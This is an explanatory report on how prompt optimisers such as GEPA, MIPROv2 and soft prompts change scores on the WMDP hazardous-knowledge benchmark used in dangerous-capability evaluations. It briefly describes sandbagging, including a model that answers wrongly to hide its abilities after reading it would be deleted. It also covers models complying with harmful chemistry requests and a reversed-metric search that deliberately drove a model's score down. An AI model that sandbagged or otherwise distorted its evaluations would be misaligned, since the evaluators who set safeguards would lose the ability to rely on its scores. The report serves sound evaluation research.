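# Automated prompt optimisation and hazardous-knowledge benchmark scores in dangerous-capability evaluations

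## Hazardous-knowledge benchmarks and how their scores are produced

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. Some evaluations give the model a long practical task, such as breaking into a practice computer. A hazardous-knowledge benchmark is instead a multiple-choice exam, with a fixed set of questions on knowledge close to what someone would need to develop weapons or carry out a cyberattack. The exam costs little to run, a program can mark it, and the result is a single percentage that is easy to put in a table with other models' scores.

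That percentage depends on both the model and the prompt. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including the question, any instructions before it, the layout of the options and the words that ask for an answer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the exam used in the model reports discussed below. Because language models are sensitive to how they are prompted, it used the same wording for every model, supplied through a public software package. Fixed wording like this is a baseline prompt. A prompt optimiser is a program that searches for better wording by proposing prompts, scoring each on example questions and keeping the best, without changing the model itself. If a different prompt gives the same model a different score, this raises the question of which score describes the model's hazardous knowledge.

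Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. Under-elicitation means measuring less than the model can do because the evaluator did too little elicitation. Sandbagging means that a model performs below its ability on an evaluation, whether because of instructions, training or its own strategy. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for wrong answers that a model gives to conceal its abilities after reading that advanced knowledge would lead to its deletion. Under-elicitation and sandbagging can look identical from the outside because both produce low scores.

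### What WMDP asks

A consortium of academics and technical consultants built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark for more than $200,000, with large contributions from the Center for AI Safety, UC Berkeley, MIT, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. The consortium objected that AI laboratories kept their hazard tests private and aimed them at a few specific routes to harm, so outsiders could neither check the results nor develop countermeasures. It also wanted a way to measure a model's hazardous knowledge before and after unlearning, which is training meant to remove specified knowledge.

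Publishing exam questions on how to build weapons would itself be hazardous, so Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three bands and drew their questions from the middle one. The bottom band is ordinary textbook material, and the top band is directly usable weapons information. The questions relate to the top band in three ways. Some cover precursors, such as published research on making existing pathogens more transmissible, which comes before the development of new ones. Others cover neighbouring knowledge, which in chemistry means material close to the boundary of what is sensitive but still on the safe side. Cybersecurity questions usually cover one of the several components a working cyberweapon needs.

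Specialists wrote the questions from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to complete, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The team dropped any question that a reviewer flagged as sensitive. Two further experts checked every biology and chemistry question solely for sensitive information, and lawyers assessed the whole set against US export-control rules.

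The team had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and used them privately to check whether accuracy on the public questions tracks accuracy on more sensitive ones. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, achieved similar accuracy on the private and public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is direct evidence that the public questions work as a proxy, but it is limited to two models from 2023, one of the three subjects and a single prompt format.

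Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 412 on chemistry and 2,225 on cybersecurity. Evaluators now use smaller sets. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a 32-billion-parameter model for programming, reports 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, and Reflection also describes 408 as the complete chemistry set. Older and newer percentage scores are therefore based on slightly different sets of questions.

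The questions in WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part, follow the stages of an attack: gathering information about a target, finding a weakness and building a tool to exploit it, launching that tool, and keeping control of the machine afterwards. The coverage is deliberately uneven, with 1,455 of the original 2,225 questions on the second stage and only 21 on the first. Li and colleagues emphasise the second stage because it is often the hardest part of an attack, while a finished tool soon reaches people with much less skill. Many of the questions show the model a piece of code or a captured network message and ask what it does. A model can often answer a biology question from memory, but may have to work out what a code fragment does, so the choice of prompt probably matters more for code questions.

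Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to put its knowledge together into a working plan. The first claim holds only if the low score is not an artefact of the prompt.

### From a question to a score

An invented item on a harmless subject has the same form as a WMDP question:

> The following is a multiple-choice question about baking.
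>
> A dough made with plenty of fresh yeast has barely risen after an hour in a cold kitchen. What should the baker try first?
>
> A. Mix in more salt
>
> B. Move the dough somewhere warmer
>
> C. Knead in more flour
>
> D. Bake it at once in a hotter oven
>
> Answer:

Evaluators turn items like this into a score by one of two procedures. Under likelihood scoring, the model never writes anything. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the evaluator feeds in the item up to the word "Answer:", reads off the probabilities of the four letters and takes the highest as the model's choice. Reflection, which scored its chemistry questions this way, gives the rule as

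ŷ = argmax log p(ℓ | x), with ℓ ranging over A, B, C and D,

where x is the formatted item, p is the probability under the model and ŷ is the predicted letter. The logarithm is a computational convenience and does not alter the order of the letters. The score is the share of questions on which ŷ matches the answer key, with equal weight for every question and no partial credit. Li and colleagues used the same procedure, and neither they nor Reflection put any worked examples in the prompt.

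Suppose that for the baking item the model gives B, the correct answer, a probability of 41%, D 30%, C 9% and A 6%, with the remaining 14% spread over other text. B is the most probable letter, so the model is marked correct. Now suppose that rewording the first line of the prompt raises D's probability by half relative to the other letters on every question, regardless of what the options are. D overtakes B and the model loses the point, although its knowledge of baking hasn't changed. This is letter preference, a tendency to favour a position in the list regardless of the option there. It can change the answer when two options have similar probabilities, but if B had been at 90%, the model would still have chosen it. A prompt that cancels an existing letter preference raises the score, and the higher score is then the better measure of the model's knowledge.

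Other prompt changes have little scope to affect scores under likelihood scoring. An instruction to reason step by step may slightly shift the probabilities of the four letters, but the model doesn't write out any reasoning. Unreadable answers and refusals cannot occur, and the absence of refusals is a reason some evaluators prefer the method. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a software package from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses likelihood scoring because it yields a valid letter even when the model's most probable response is to refuse. That letter may be less trustworthy, because if nearly all the probability is on a refusal, the ranking of A to D depends on the small amount that remains.

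In the second procedure, the model writes out its answer. The evaluator sends the item with an instruction on how to state the answer, a program (the parser) searches the model's response for a letter, and the evaluator compares that letter with the key. Models trained to reason may write pages of working first. Meta used this procedure and allowed up to 65,536 tokens per response (a token is a short piece of text, about a word or less). It said it set this generous limit to avoid under-elicitation. Most models generate text partly at random, so a second run can give a different score.

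A prompt can affect the score in many more ways here. It can lead the model to work through a code fragment before choosing a letter, or to answer at once. It can also determine whether the parser can read the reply. Reflection had this problem on three other biology exams, where the standard software's instructions were to finish with the word ANSWER, a colon and a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign along with their answer, and the parser then treated clear choices as missing. Reflection removed the sign before parsing for all models. Meta found that Llama 4 Maverick and its own Code World Model occasionally gave badly formatted answers, and used a second language model to extract the intended letter.

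Faults of this kind can change a score by several points. If a parser cannot read 5% of a model's answers, and three quarters of those were correct, the score is almost four points too low. An optimised prompt that happened to fix the formatting would recover those points, and the model would appear to know more chemistry than the earlier score suggested.

Choosing a scoring procedure also means deciding how much effort to put into elicitation. For its biology exams, Reflection ran each model at its highest reasoning effort and let it write up to about 64,000 tokens. For WMDP's chemistry questions, it used likelihood scoring, which prevents the same models from reasoning. This is defensible because the procedure matches the benchmark's original protocol and many chemistry questions probably call for recall. However, it means that the report's chemistry and biology results reflect different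 standards of effort.

### Chance and refusals

With four options, random guessing earns 25% on average, so a score of 25% is evidence of no knowledge. The usual correction assumes that a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score s is then k + (1 − k)/4, and solving for k gives

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75.

Correcting for guessing turns a score of 78.2% into 70.9%, and one of 62.4% into 49.9%. The gap between the two scores grows by a third, from about 16 points to 21, and so do the effect of any prompt and the statistical uncertainty. The correction crudely assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all four options. A model that can rule out two options but can't choose between the others will score 50% on such questions, which the formula converts to full knowledge of a third of them. The corrected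 figure is best treated as a reminder that guessing alone produces a raw score of about 25%.

Models rarely refuse to answer WMDP questions. If refusals were common, a prompt could raise a model's score simply by persuading it to answer, and the gain would reflect its willingness rather than its knowledge. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial models with their safeguards in place and found refusal rates on the chemistry questions "vanishingly small". Meta recorded no refusals on biology and chemistry from three of the four models it tested. The fourth, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, or seven of the 408 in chemistry. Even if the model knew all seven answers, a prompt that removed every refusal could add no more than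 1.7 points to its chemistry score, so any larger gain must have another cause.

Refusal rates on WMDP are low because its questions look harmless enough not to trigger safety training. On two private Meta exams about laboratory work with dangerous biological agents, gpt-oss-120b refused between 3% and 4% of the questions. A model with stricter safeguards might refuse more often on WMDP too, so the refusal rate is worth checking in each evaluation.

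Bowen and colleagues separately measured models' willingness to answer openly harmful requests. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chemistry questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10% to 15% of the requests, and GPT-4o with 50%. The sample is small, but the difference between roughly five and twenty requests is hard to attribute to chance. On the multiple-choice version, o1 and GPT-4o had both scored between 70% and 75%, so models with nearly the same score can differ widely in how often they comply with harmful requests.

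### Scores in current model reports

Meta tested Code World Model against three other open-weight models, and all the models gave written answers. The figures are percentages of correct answers with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 76.5 ± 4.2 | 70.5 ± 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 73.3 ± 4.3 | 61.4 ± 2.1 |
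| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 ± 2.0 | 65.9 ± 4.6 | 69.0 ± 2.1 |
| Code World Model | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 64.6 ± 4.5 | 63.6 ± 2.2 |

The chemistry intervals are about twice as wide as the others because the chemistry set is much smaller. In biology, Code World Model is clearly behind the rest. In chemistry, it trails Llama 4 Maverick, but its position relative to Qwen3-Coder is largely uncertain.

Reflection used likelihood scoring to test a group of open models on the 408 chemistry questions, and their scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. GLM-5.3 scored highest, followed by GLM-5.2 at 77.5% and Kimi K3 at 77.0%. Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 62.4%. Reflection's discussion gives no intervals for these scores, but the sampling uncertainty for a score near 78% is about four points either way, which is larger than the 1.2-point gap (five questions) between first and third place.

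Comparing scores across reports is riskier than comparing them within one. Llama 4 Maverick's 76.5% and Kimi K3's 77.0% were obtained by different methods, since Maverick wrote its answers and Kimi K3 did not. Comparisons over time have the same weakness. In 2024, Li and colleagues used likelihood scoring to measure Yi-34B at 76.3% in biology and 45.8% in cybersecurity. Code World Model, which is about the same size, scored two points higher in biology and almost 18 points higher in cybersecurity. Some of the cybersecurity difference is surely real, since Code World Model is newer and specialises in code. Some may come from letting the model reason about code fragments before it answers, and some from the change in the question set. The published scores are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

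These details matter because Meta and Reflection both judge risk by comparison. Meta put Code World Model in the "moderate" category of its risk framework largely because it performs at or below the level of models that anyone can already download. Reflection used similar reasoning to rate Beam's chemical-weapons risk "Limited", after weighing the WMDP score with other evidence. If a prompt suits the comparison models better than the new model, the new model looks safer than it is.

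Meta computed its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the questions and, where there were several runs, the model's responses. The intervals therefore estimate how much the score might vary with other questions or another run under the same prompt, but not with a different prompt.

Meta compared prompts by hand, trying six system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a question) on Code World Model with four other biology exams. One asked the model to imagine a panel of three experts, another told it to take a deep breath and go step by step, and one condition had no system prompt. The best and worst prompts differed by 3.5 to 5.1 points, depending on the exam. Meta called the differences small, and on exams of 100 or 200 questions some of the spread will be noise. Having no system prompt scored highest or tied for highest on three of the four exams, so Meta ran the model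 that way for its text-only biology and chemistry tests, including WMDP.

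## How automated prompt optimisers work

Meta did a small search by hand when it compared six system prompts. A prompt optimiser automates the search, including writing the candidate prompts. It doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model knows), so any change in the score comes from the prompt or from random variation between runs.

### The problem and the loop

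Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, define the problem for software that chains several model calls together. For an exam, where each question takes one call, their definition reduces to

p* = argmax over p of (1/n) Σ μ(M(xᵢ; p), yᵢ), summing over i = 1 to n.

Here p is the prompt, M is the model with its weights fixed, xᵢ is one of n example questions and yᵢ is its answer in the key. The metric μ is a rule that turns the model's answer into a number. On a multiple-choice exam, the obvious metric gives 1 for the right letter and 0 for anything else. The average is then the percentage score, and p* is the prompt with the highest average score.

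Nobody can solve this problem exactly, because there are too many possible prompts to try and the metric scores only the final answer, without showing which phrase in the prompt helped. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also assume that the person optimising cannot see inside the model, has few examples and can make few model calls. An outside evaluator testing a commercial model is usually in that position. Optimisers therefore look for a good prompt within a limited number of runs, where one run is one attempt at one question, plus the marking.

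Most current methods are variations on this loop:

```
split the questions into training, validation and test sets
pool = {baseline prompt}, with its score on the validation set
repeat until the budget runs out:
    propose a new prompt, using the pool and past results
    score it on a small batch of training questions
    if it beats the prompt it came from:
        score it on the validation set and add it to the pool
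    otherwise:
        discard it
winner = the prompt in the pool with the best validation score
score the winner once on the test set, and report that score
```

Testing proposals on a small batch saves money, since most are no improvement and a few questions are often enough to reject them. The held-out test set guards against selection bias, because the prompt that scores best on the validation questions usually does so partly by luck.

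Setting questions aside makes the test score less precise, especially on a small benchmark. If an evaluator split WMDP's 408 chemistry questions into three equal parts, the test set would have 136, and a score near 75% would have a sampling uncertainty of about seven points either way, compared with four on the full set. An evaluator could avoid this by optimising on a different chemistry exam and keeping all 408 questions for the test, but the prompt might then suit the other exam better than WMDP.

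The idea of having a language model write the candidates goes back to APE, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2022. APE prompts a model to infer an instruction from example questions and answers, scores several such instructions, and can then prompt for rewordings of the good ones. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues introduced OPRO, which adds a memory of earlier attempts. OPRO gives the model a list of earlier prompts with their scores, sorted from worst to best, and instructs it to write a new prompt that would score higher.

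Their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, show why a search might be worthwhile. Google's PaLM 2-L model scored 34.0% with no instruction and 71.8% with the well-known phrase "Let's think step by step". A longer instruction from APE, which also asked for step-by-step work, reached only 58.8%. OPRO's best prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and it scored 80.2%. Few people would have predicted a gap of more than 20 points between the APE and OPRO instructions, which ask for nearly the same thing. But the benefit doesn't necessarily carry over to other models and subjects. Meta's deep-breath prompt did no better than no system prompt on most of its biology exams.

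How well OPRO works depends on the model that writes the prompts. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tested the method again with three Llama 2 models and Google's Gemini-Pro, generating eight new instructions at each of 100 steps, and reported that small models are limited as optimisers. Current tools usually let the user assign prompt writing to a stronger model than the one under test.

### MIPROv2 and GEPA

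Both optimisers come with DSPy, an open-source library for building software out of language-model calls. MIPROv2 is the current version of MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced. It prepares all its material before searching for the best combination.

MIPROv2 prepares worked examples by running the model on training questions and saving the attempts that scored well. It can place these examples in the prompt ahead of the real question. It then has a language model write candidate instructions using a summary of the data, a description of the program and some of the successful attempts. At its "heavy" setting, MIPROv2 prepares 18 instructions and 18 sets of worked examples. For a single prompt, that makes 324 combinations, which is too many to score properly.

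MIPROv2 chooses which combinations to try using a statistical model of past scores, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator. The estimator divides past trials into a good group and the rest, and favours choices that are more common in the good group. Suppose the best five of 20 trials form the good group. If instruction 7 appears in three of those five (60%) and in one of the other 15 (about 7%), the next trial will probably use it again. The estimator also smooths these frequencies, so that a single lucky trial counts for less, and considers instructions and examples jointly. Each trial uses only a small random batch of questions. At intervals, MIPROv2 takes the combination with the best average so far and scores it on the full set. At the end, it returns the best of the fully scored combinations.

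MIPROv2 cannot improve its instructions once the search has begun, so if all 18 are poor, it can only choose the best of them. In tests with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that MIPRO beat simpler optimisers on five of seven tasks, by up to 13 points. Worked examples often contributed most of the gain, but instructions mattered more on tasks with conditional rules.

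Li and colleagues and Reflection both ran WMDP without worked examples, so a MIPROv2 prompt would both change the wording and add examples. A version of MIPROv2 optimises only the instructions, and an evaluator who wants to know how much the wording matters should probably use it.

GEPA works differently because it revises prompts as it goes. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe in *GEPA* that a score discards most of the useful information in a run. A zero can mean that the model lacked a fact, made an arithmetic slip or wrote its answer in the wrong format, and the transcript often shows which. GEPA therefore gives a second model, the reflection model, the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback from the marking program. The reflection model diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.

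GEPA draws three training questions at a time. It runs an existing prompt on them, has the reflection model revise that prompt, and runs the revision on the same three questions. If the total score improves, GEPA adds the revision to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set.

GEPA keeps every prompt that is best, or joint best, on at least one validation question, unless another prompt does at least as well on every question and better on some. It then picks one of these prompts at random to revise, with odds proportional to the number of questions on which that prompt is best. Always revising the prompt with the highest score tends to get stuck, because the search uses up its attempts on small changes to one idea. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always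 revising the top scorer.

An invented set of 120 baking questions, each with four options, has 40 for training, 40 for validation and 40 for testing. With the baseline prompt, "Answer the question", the model gets 24 of the 40 validation questions right. GEPA then draws three training questions, and the model gets one right. On the second, it reasons correctly but finishes with "so the warm spot is best", and the parser finds no letter. On the third, about scaling a recipe from six rolls to 15, it gives a quantity of flour without calculating it. The reflection model reads the transcripts and writes a new prompt with instructions to work out any quantities first and finish with a single capital letter. The model gets all three questions right with this prompt, so GEPA adds the new prompt to its pool of candidates.

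On the validation set the new prompt scores 29 out of 40. The two prompts compare like this:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | 21 | 3 |
| **Baseline wrong** | 8 | 8 |

The baseline prompt stays in the pool because it alone gets three of the questions right. It is best or joint best on 32 questions (the 24 it answers correctly and the eight on which both prompts score zero), while the new prompt is best or joint best on 37. GEPA chooses which prompt to revise next in proportion to these counts, so the new prompt has a 37/69 (54%) chance of being chosen over the baseline.

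The round used 46 runs, with three for each of the two prompts on the small batch and 40 for validation. If the new prompt had failed on the batch, the round would have used only six. This is why most of GEPA's budget goes to validation, as Agrawal and colleagues report. Suppose that when the budget runs out, the best prompt in the pool scores 32 out of 40 on validation. On the test set it scores 29 out of 40 and the baseline scores 25. The result to report is the test-set rise from 62.5% to 72.5%, rather than the larger rise on validation, from 60% to 80%.

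GEPA needs transcripts, and scoring an exam like WMDP by likelihood produces none. The marking program could report the probabilities of the four letters, but the reflection model would have to infer the reasons behind them, so GEPA probably suits written answers much better. Its standard instructions also tell the reflection model to collect specialist facts about the task and put them in the prompt. This is useful for a company building a product, but on a test of knowledge, some of the knowledge behind a higher score may come from the reflection model or the answer key.

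### GEPA's published results and outside tests

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks. HotpotQA consists of questions whose answers are spread over several Wikipedia articles, and HoVer tests whether a system can find the articles needed to check a claim. PUPA tests whether a system can get help from an outside model without leaking private details. IFBench tests whether a model follows exact constraints on its output, and AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math are mathematics tests. They mainly compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights by rewarding its better answers. GRPO used 24,000 runs on each task. The scores below are percentages on held-out questions with Qwen3 8B.

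| Task | Baseline | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's budget in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

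The paper's main claim is that GEPA beats GRPO by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer runs. The average is right, at 5.9 percentage points, although GRPO won on AIME-2025. The 35-fold figure counts only the 678 runs GEPA took to find its best prompt on IFBench. GEPA's full budget there was 3,593 runs, and nobody can know in advance when the best prompt will turn up. On average, GEPA's full budget was about a sixth of GRPO's. The 35-fold figure also compares GEPA with a GRPO run that ended below the baseline on IFBench.

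GEPA beats MIPROv2 by the claimed margin of over 10% on only some tasks. With Qwen3 8B, the margin was 12 points on AIME-2025 and 10 on PUPA, but averaged seven. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA averaged 65.2% and MIPROv2 58.7%, from a baseline of 53.0%. This is still a clear lead, and the GEPA runs with GPT-4.1 mini cost only $86 in total.

None of the six tasks is a multiple-choice exam on specialist knowledge. The largest gains with Qwen3 8B, between 11 and 20 points, came on HotpotQA, HoVer and PUPA, where the system makes several model calls in sequence and a good prompt can describe the purpose of each. The two mathematics tests are closer to WMDP in form, because the model reasons from one question to one answer. On these tests, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's scores by 4.7 points on AIME-2025 and 3.3 on LiveBench-Math, and GPT-4.1 mini's by 10.0 and 5.9. AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so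 4.7 points is about one and a half problems, although the evaluators ran each problem five times.

An optimised prompt can also do worse than the one it replaced. MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3 8B's score on AIME-2025 by seven points, and a variant of GEPA that merges successful prompts lowered its score on IFBench by almost nine. The merged prompt had probably become too specific to the constraints in the training questions, which differ from those in IFBench's test questions.

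GEPA's prompts transferred reasonably well between models. Agrawal and colleagues tested prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B on GPT-4.1 mini without changing them. The average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini itself. An evaluator could therefore search for prompts on a cheap open model and still recover much of the gain on an expensive one, although this evidence comes from a single pair of models.

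All these figures come from the method's developers, and five of MIPRO's seven authors also co-wrote the GEPA paper. *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, a tutorial from DSPy's developers, reports a similarly large gain. A small OpenAI model wrote haiku, a program marked them against a list of rules, and GEPA raised the score from 78.1% to 90.1%. The starting prompt asked only for a classical haiku, while the optimised prompt included many of the marking rules, such as avoiding the first person and using few adjectives. Much of the gain may therefore have come from telling the model how its work would be marked. An optimiser can gain little this way on a multiple-choice exam, because the format already makes clear that the model must pick a letter.

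An outside test of GEPA found a much smaller gain. In *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows*, Susnjak (2026) used GEPA on a step in evidence synthesis, the work of combining published research on a question. A 7-billion-parameter model read titles and abstracts from a dataset of 1,194 papers and decided which papers a review should consider. Susnjak repeated the experiment with five random splits of the dataset. The measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of relevant papers that the model found with the share of its selections that were relevant. F1 was 0.840 before optimisation and 0.848 at the best of four optimisation budgets, a mean gain of 0.008 with a standard deviation of the same size. F1 was lower at the largest budget than at the best one.

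Susnjak was demonstrating a procedure and warns against judging GEPA by this test. The test covers one task and one small model, and its starting prompt was already detailed. But a careful evaluator would also start with a detailed prompt, so the small gain is at least as relevant to dangerous-capability evaluations as the large ones.

### The metric sets the direction

Nothing in the loop requires the metric to reward correct answers. Replace μ with 1 − μ, and the same program searches for the prompt under which the model scores lowest:

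p₋ = argmax over p of (1/n) Σ [1 − μ(M(xᵢ; p), yᵢ)] = argmin over p of (1/n) Σ μ(M(xᵢ; p), yᵢ).

The proposals, batches, pool and final test stay the same. In the baking example, a revision would now join the pool if the model got fewer of the three questions right.

Agrawal and colleagues reversed the metric in GEPA, a prompt optimiser, so that it searched for prompts that lowered a model's score. They required that the prompt not contradict the task and still contain everything the model needed to solve it. They ran the search on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, then tested the resulting prompt five times on each of the 30 problems in AIME-2025. GPT-5 mini's score fell from 76% to 10%.

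When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model had ended most of them by copying the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of giving its answer. The prompt had combined irrelevant material with a strict formatting rule, which the model followed literally. The fault resembles the stray dollar sign in Reflection's tests, except that here a search was used to produce it deliberately. The 66-point fall is therefore weak evidence about the model's mathematical ability. Likelihood scoring would rule out this failure.

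Lowering a score is probably easier than raising one. A prompt can raise a score only as far as the model's ability allows, but it can lower the score by disrupting any step between reading the question and stating the answer. On the same exam, GEPA's search for better prompts had raised the score by 5 points with one model and 10 with another. These gains are only loosely comparable with the result of the reversed-metric experiment, which used a third model whose starting score was much higher and could therefore drop further.

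Every user of an optimiser chooses a metric, and reversing the metric is the extreme case of that choice. Susnjak writes that the optimiser finds "a prompt that maximises the declared metric", and that no metric is neutral. In a literature review, missing a relevant paper is worse than reading an irrelevant one, so he scored a correct decision 1, a wrong inclusion 0.4 and a wrong exclusion 0. He calls the 0.4 a policy choice and recommends that users fix such values before the final search and publish them with the prompt.

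Susnjak also recalculated the results with other values for a wrong inclusion. At 0.2, the prompts from the smallest search budget scored slightly below the unoptimised prompt (0.813 against 0.818). At 0.6, they scored highest of all the settings (0.887). The differences are within the noise, and Susnjak didn't repeat the search, but both calculations used the same model answers and differed only in the value given to a wrong inclusion.

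Evaluators face similar choices when scoring hazardous-knowledge benchmarks. If they count a refusal as a wrong answer, the optimiser will favour prompts that overcome refusals. If they leave refusals out of the average, a prompt can score higher by making the model refuse questions it would have got wrong. Unreadable answers raise the same problem. Refusals on WMDP are rare enough that the way they are scored makes little difference to an ordinary score, but an optimiser tries many prompts and will select one that raises the score this way if it finds one.

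### Soft prompts

MIPROv2 and GEPA search among prompts made of words. A language model converts each token of such a prompt into a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, by looking it up in a fixed table. With a soft prompt, the evaluator skips the table and puts lists of numbers of the same length directly into the model's input. These lists don't have to match any entry in the table, so a soft prompt may not correspond to any words.

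Because the numbers in a soft prompt can vary continuously, the search can use gradient descent, the method used to train the model itself. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes optimising soft prompts this way to discover what models can do. The program inserts the soft prompt, runs the model and calculates the loss, a measure of how far the output is from the desired one. It then works out how a slight change in each number would affect the loss and adjusts all the numbers together, leaving the model's weights unchanged. This gives the search more information per run than a text optimiser, which gets only a score, such as two out of three, and perhaps some comments.

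This requires access to the model's weights and input embeddings. Developers have this access for their own models, and anyone has it for an open-weight model, but an outside evaluator who can only send text to a commercial model does not. Nordby considers this restriction an advantage because a tool that draws out dangerous abilities is of little use to an attacker unless the model's weights are available.

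Every prompt made of words is also a possible soft prompt, since its embeddings are lists of numbers. The best soft prompt of a given length must therefore do at least as well as the best worded prompt of that length, and may do much better. In Pythia-70m, the smallest model that Nordby used, each position in a worded prompt holds one of about 50,000 tokens, while each position in a soft prompt holds 512 numbers that can take any value. A soft prompt with 64 positions has 32,768 numbers to adjust, about 80 for every chemistry question in WMDP. Tuning that many numbers could fit the prompt to the pattern of an answer key, so a held-out test set matters even more than it does for worded prompts.

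Nordby's main proposal is to use the length of the soft prompt as a measure of how close a model is to a behaviour. The conditional distance is the smallest number of soft tokens that brings the loss down to a chosen threshold T:

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T },

where D is the set of examples and L is the loss after training a soft prompt of n tokens. If one token is enough, the behaviour is readily accessible. If hundreds are not enough, the model may not be capable of it. Pythia-70m needed only four soft tokens to repeat a one-token string almost perfectly. On chess, its loss kept falling until the soft prompt had about 512 tokens. Even then the models struggled to produce legal moves, and Nordby suggests that the long prompts had mostly improved surface features such as the notation. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence of ability unless someone also checks the output.

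Nordby makes a bolder claim about models that conceal what they can do. If gradient descent could train a model, the argument goes, it can also access the model's inner workings, so the model cannot hide them from a soft prompt. A small experiment with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, offers some support. Its chat-trained version is slightly worse than the original at predicting ordinary text, and a 64-token soft prompt closed most of this gap without changing the weights. But the argument shows only that the information is available to the search, which can still fail to find it. On a path-finding task, two of the three models did better with 16 soft tokens than with 64, although 64 can in principle do everything that 16 can. Nordby thinks training probably stopped too early.

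Nordby, an independent researcher, ran these experiments on a single graphics card. The models had between 70 million and 1.1 billion parameters, most of the training ended before the loss levelled off, and none of the tasks was a multiple-choice exam. The main argument for using soft prompts to elicit a large model's hazardous knowledge is therefore the size of the space they can search, and searching that space well could be harder in practice with a large model than with these small ones.

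## How far optimised prompts raise scores on ordinary models

Searches found no published study that ran a current prompt optimiser, such as GEPA or MIPROv2, on WMDP with an ordinary model. They also found none for the similar cybersecurity exams CyberMetric and SecEval, though one may exist. The evidence is indirect and comes from exams in science, medicine and mathematics, and from a cybersecurity task that isn't multiple choice. In the most informative of these experiments, the best prompt scored about six points above a bare one. Most of the gain came from letting the model reason before it answered, and automated prompt search added almost nothing on average.

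### Reasoning and search on seven benchmarks

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, separated the effect of reasoning from that of search by testing six models with five prompts each. They used HELM, a public system for comparing language models that usually gives every model the same fixed prompt. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B. Only o3-mini was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering.

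Of the seven benchmarks, GPQA is the most similar to WMDP. It contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and physics. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, HeadQA and MedBullets contain medical exam questions, and GSM8K contains school maths problems. In MedCalc-Bench the model calculates a value from a patient's notes, and in Medec it looks for errors in clinical notes.

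The five prompts were:

- Baseline: HELM's usual instruction, with no worked examples and no request to reason.
- Layout: the same instruction in DSPy's standard layout.
- Reasoning: the same layout, plus a request to reason step by step.
- BFRS: the reasoning prompt plus up to three worked examples. The optimiser tries 16 random sets of examples and keeps the best.
- MIPROv2: the reasoning prompt with up to three worked examples and a rewritten instruction, chosen over 13 trials.

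Averaging the six models' published scores gives these percentages:

| Benchmark | Baseline | Layout | Reasoning | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 48.0 | 52.7 | 57.6 | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.2 | 65.3 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 71.0 |
| HeadQA | 86.9 | 85.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| MedBullets | 63.8 | 65.0 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 68.8 |
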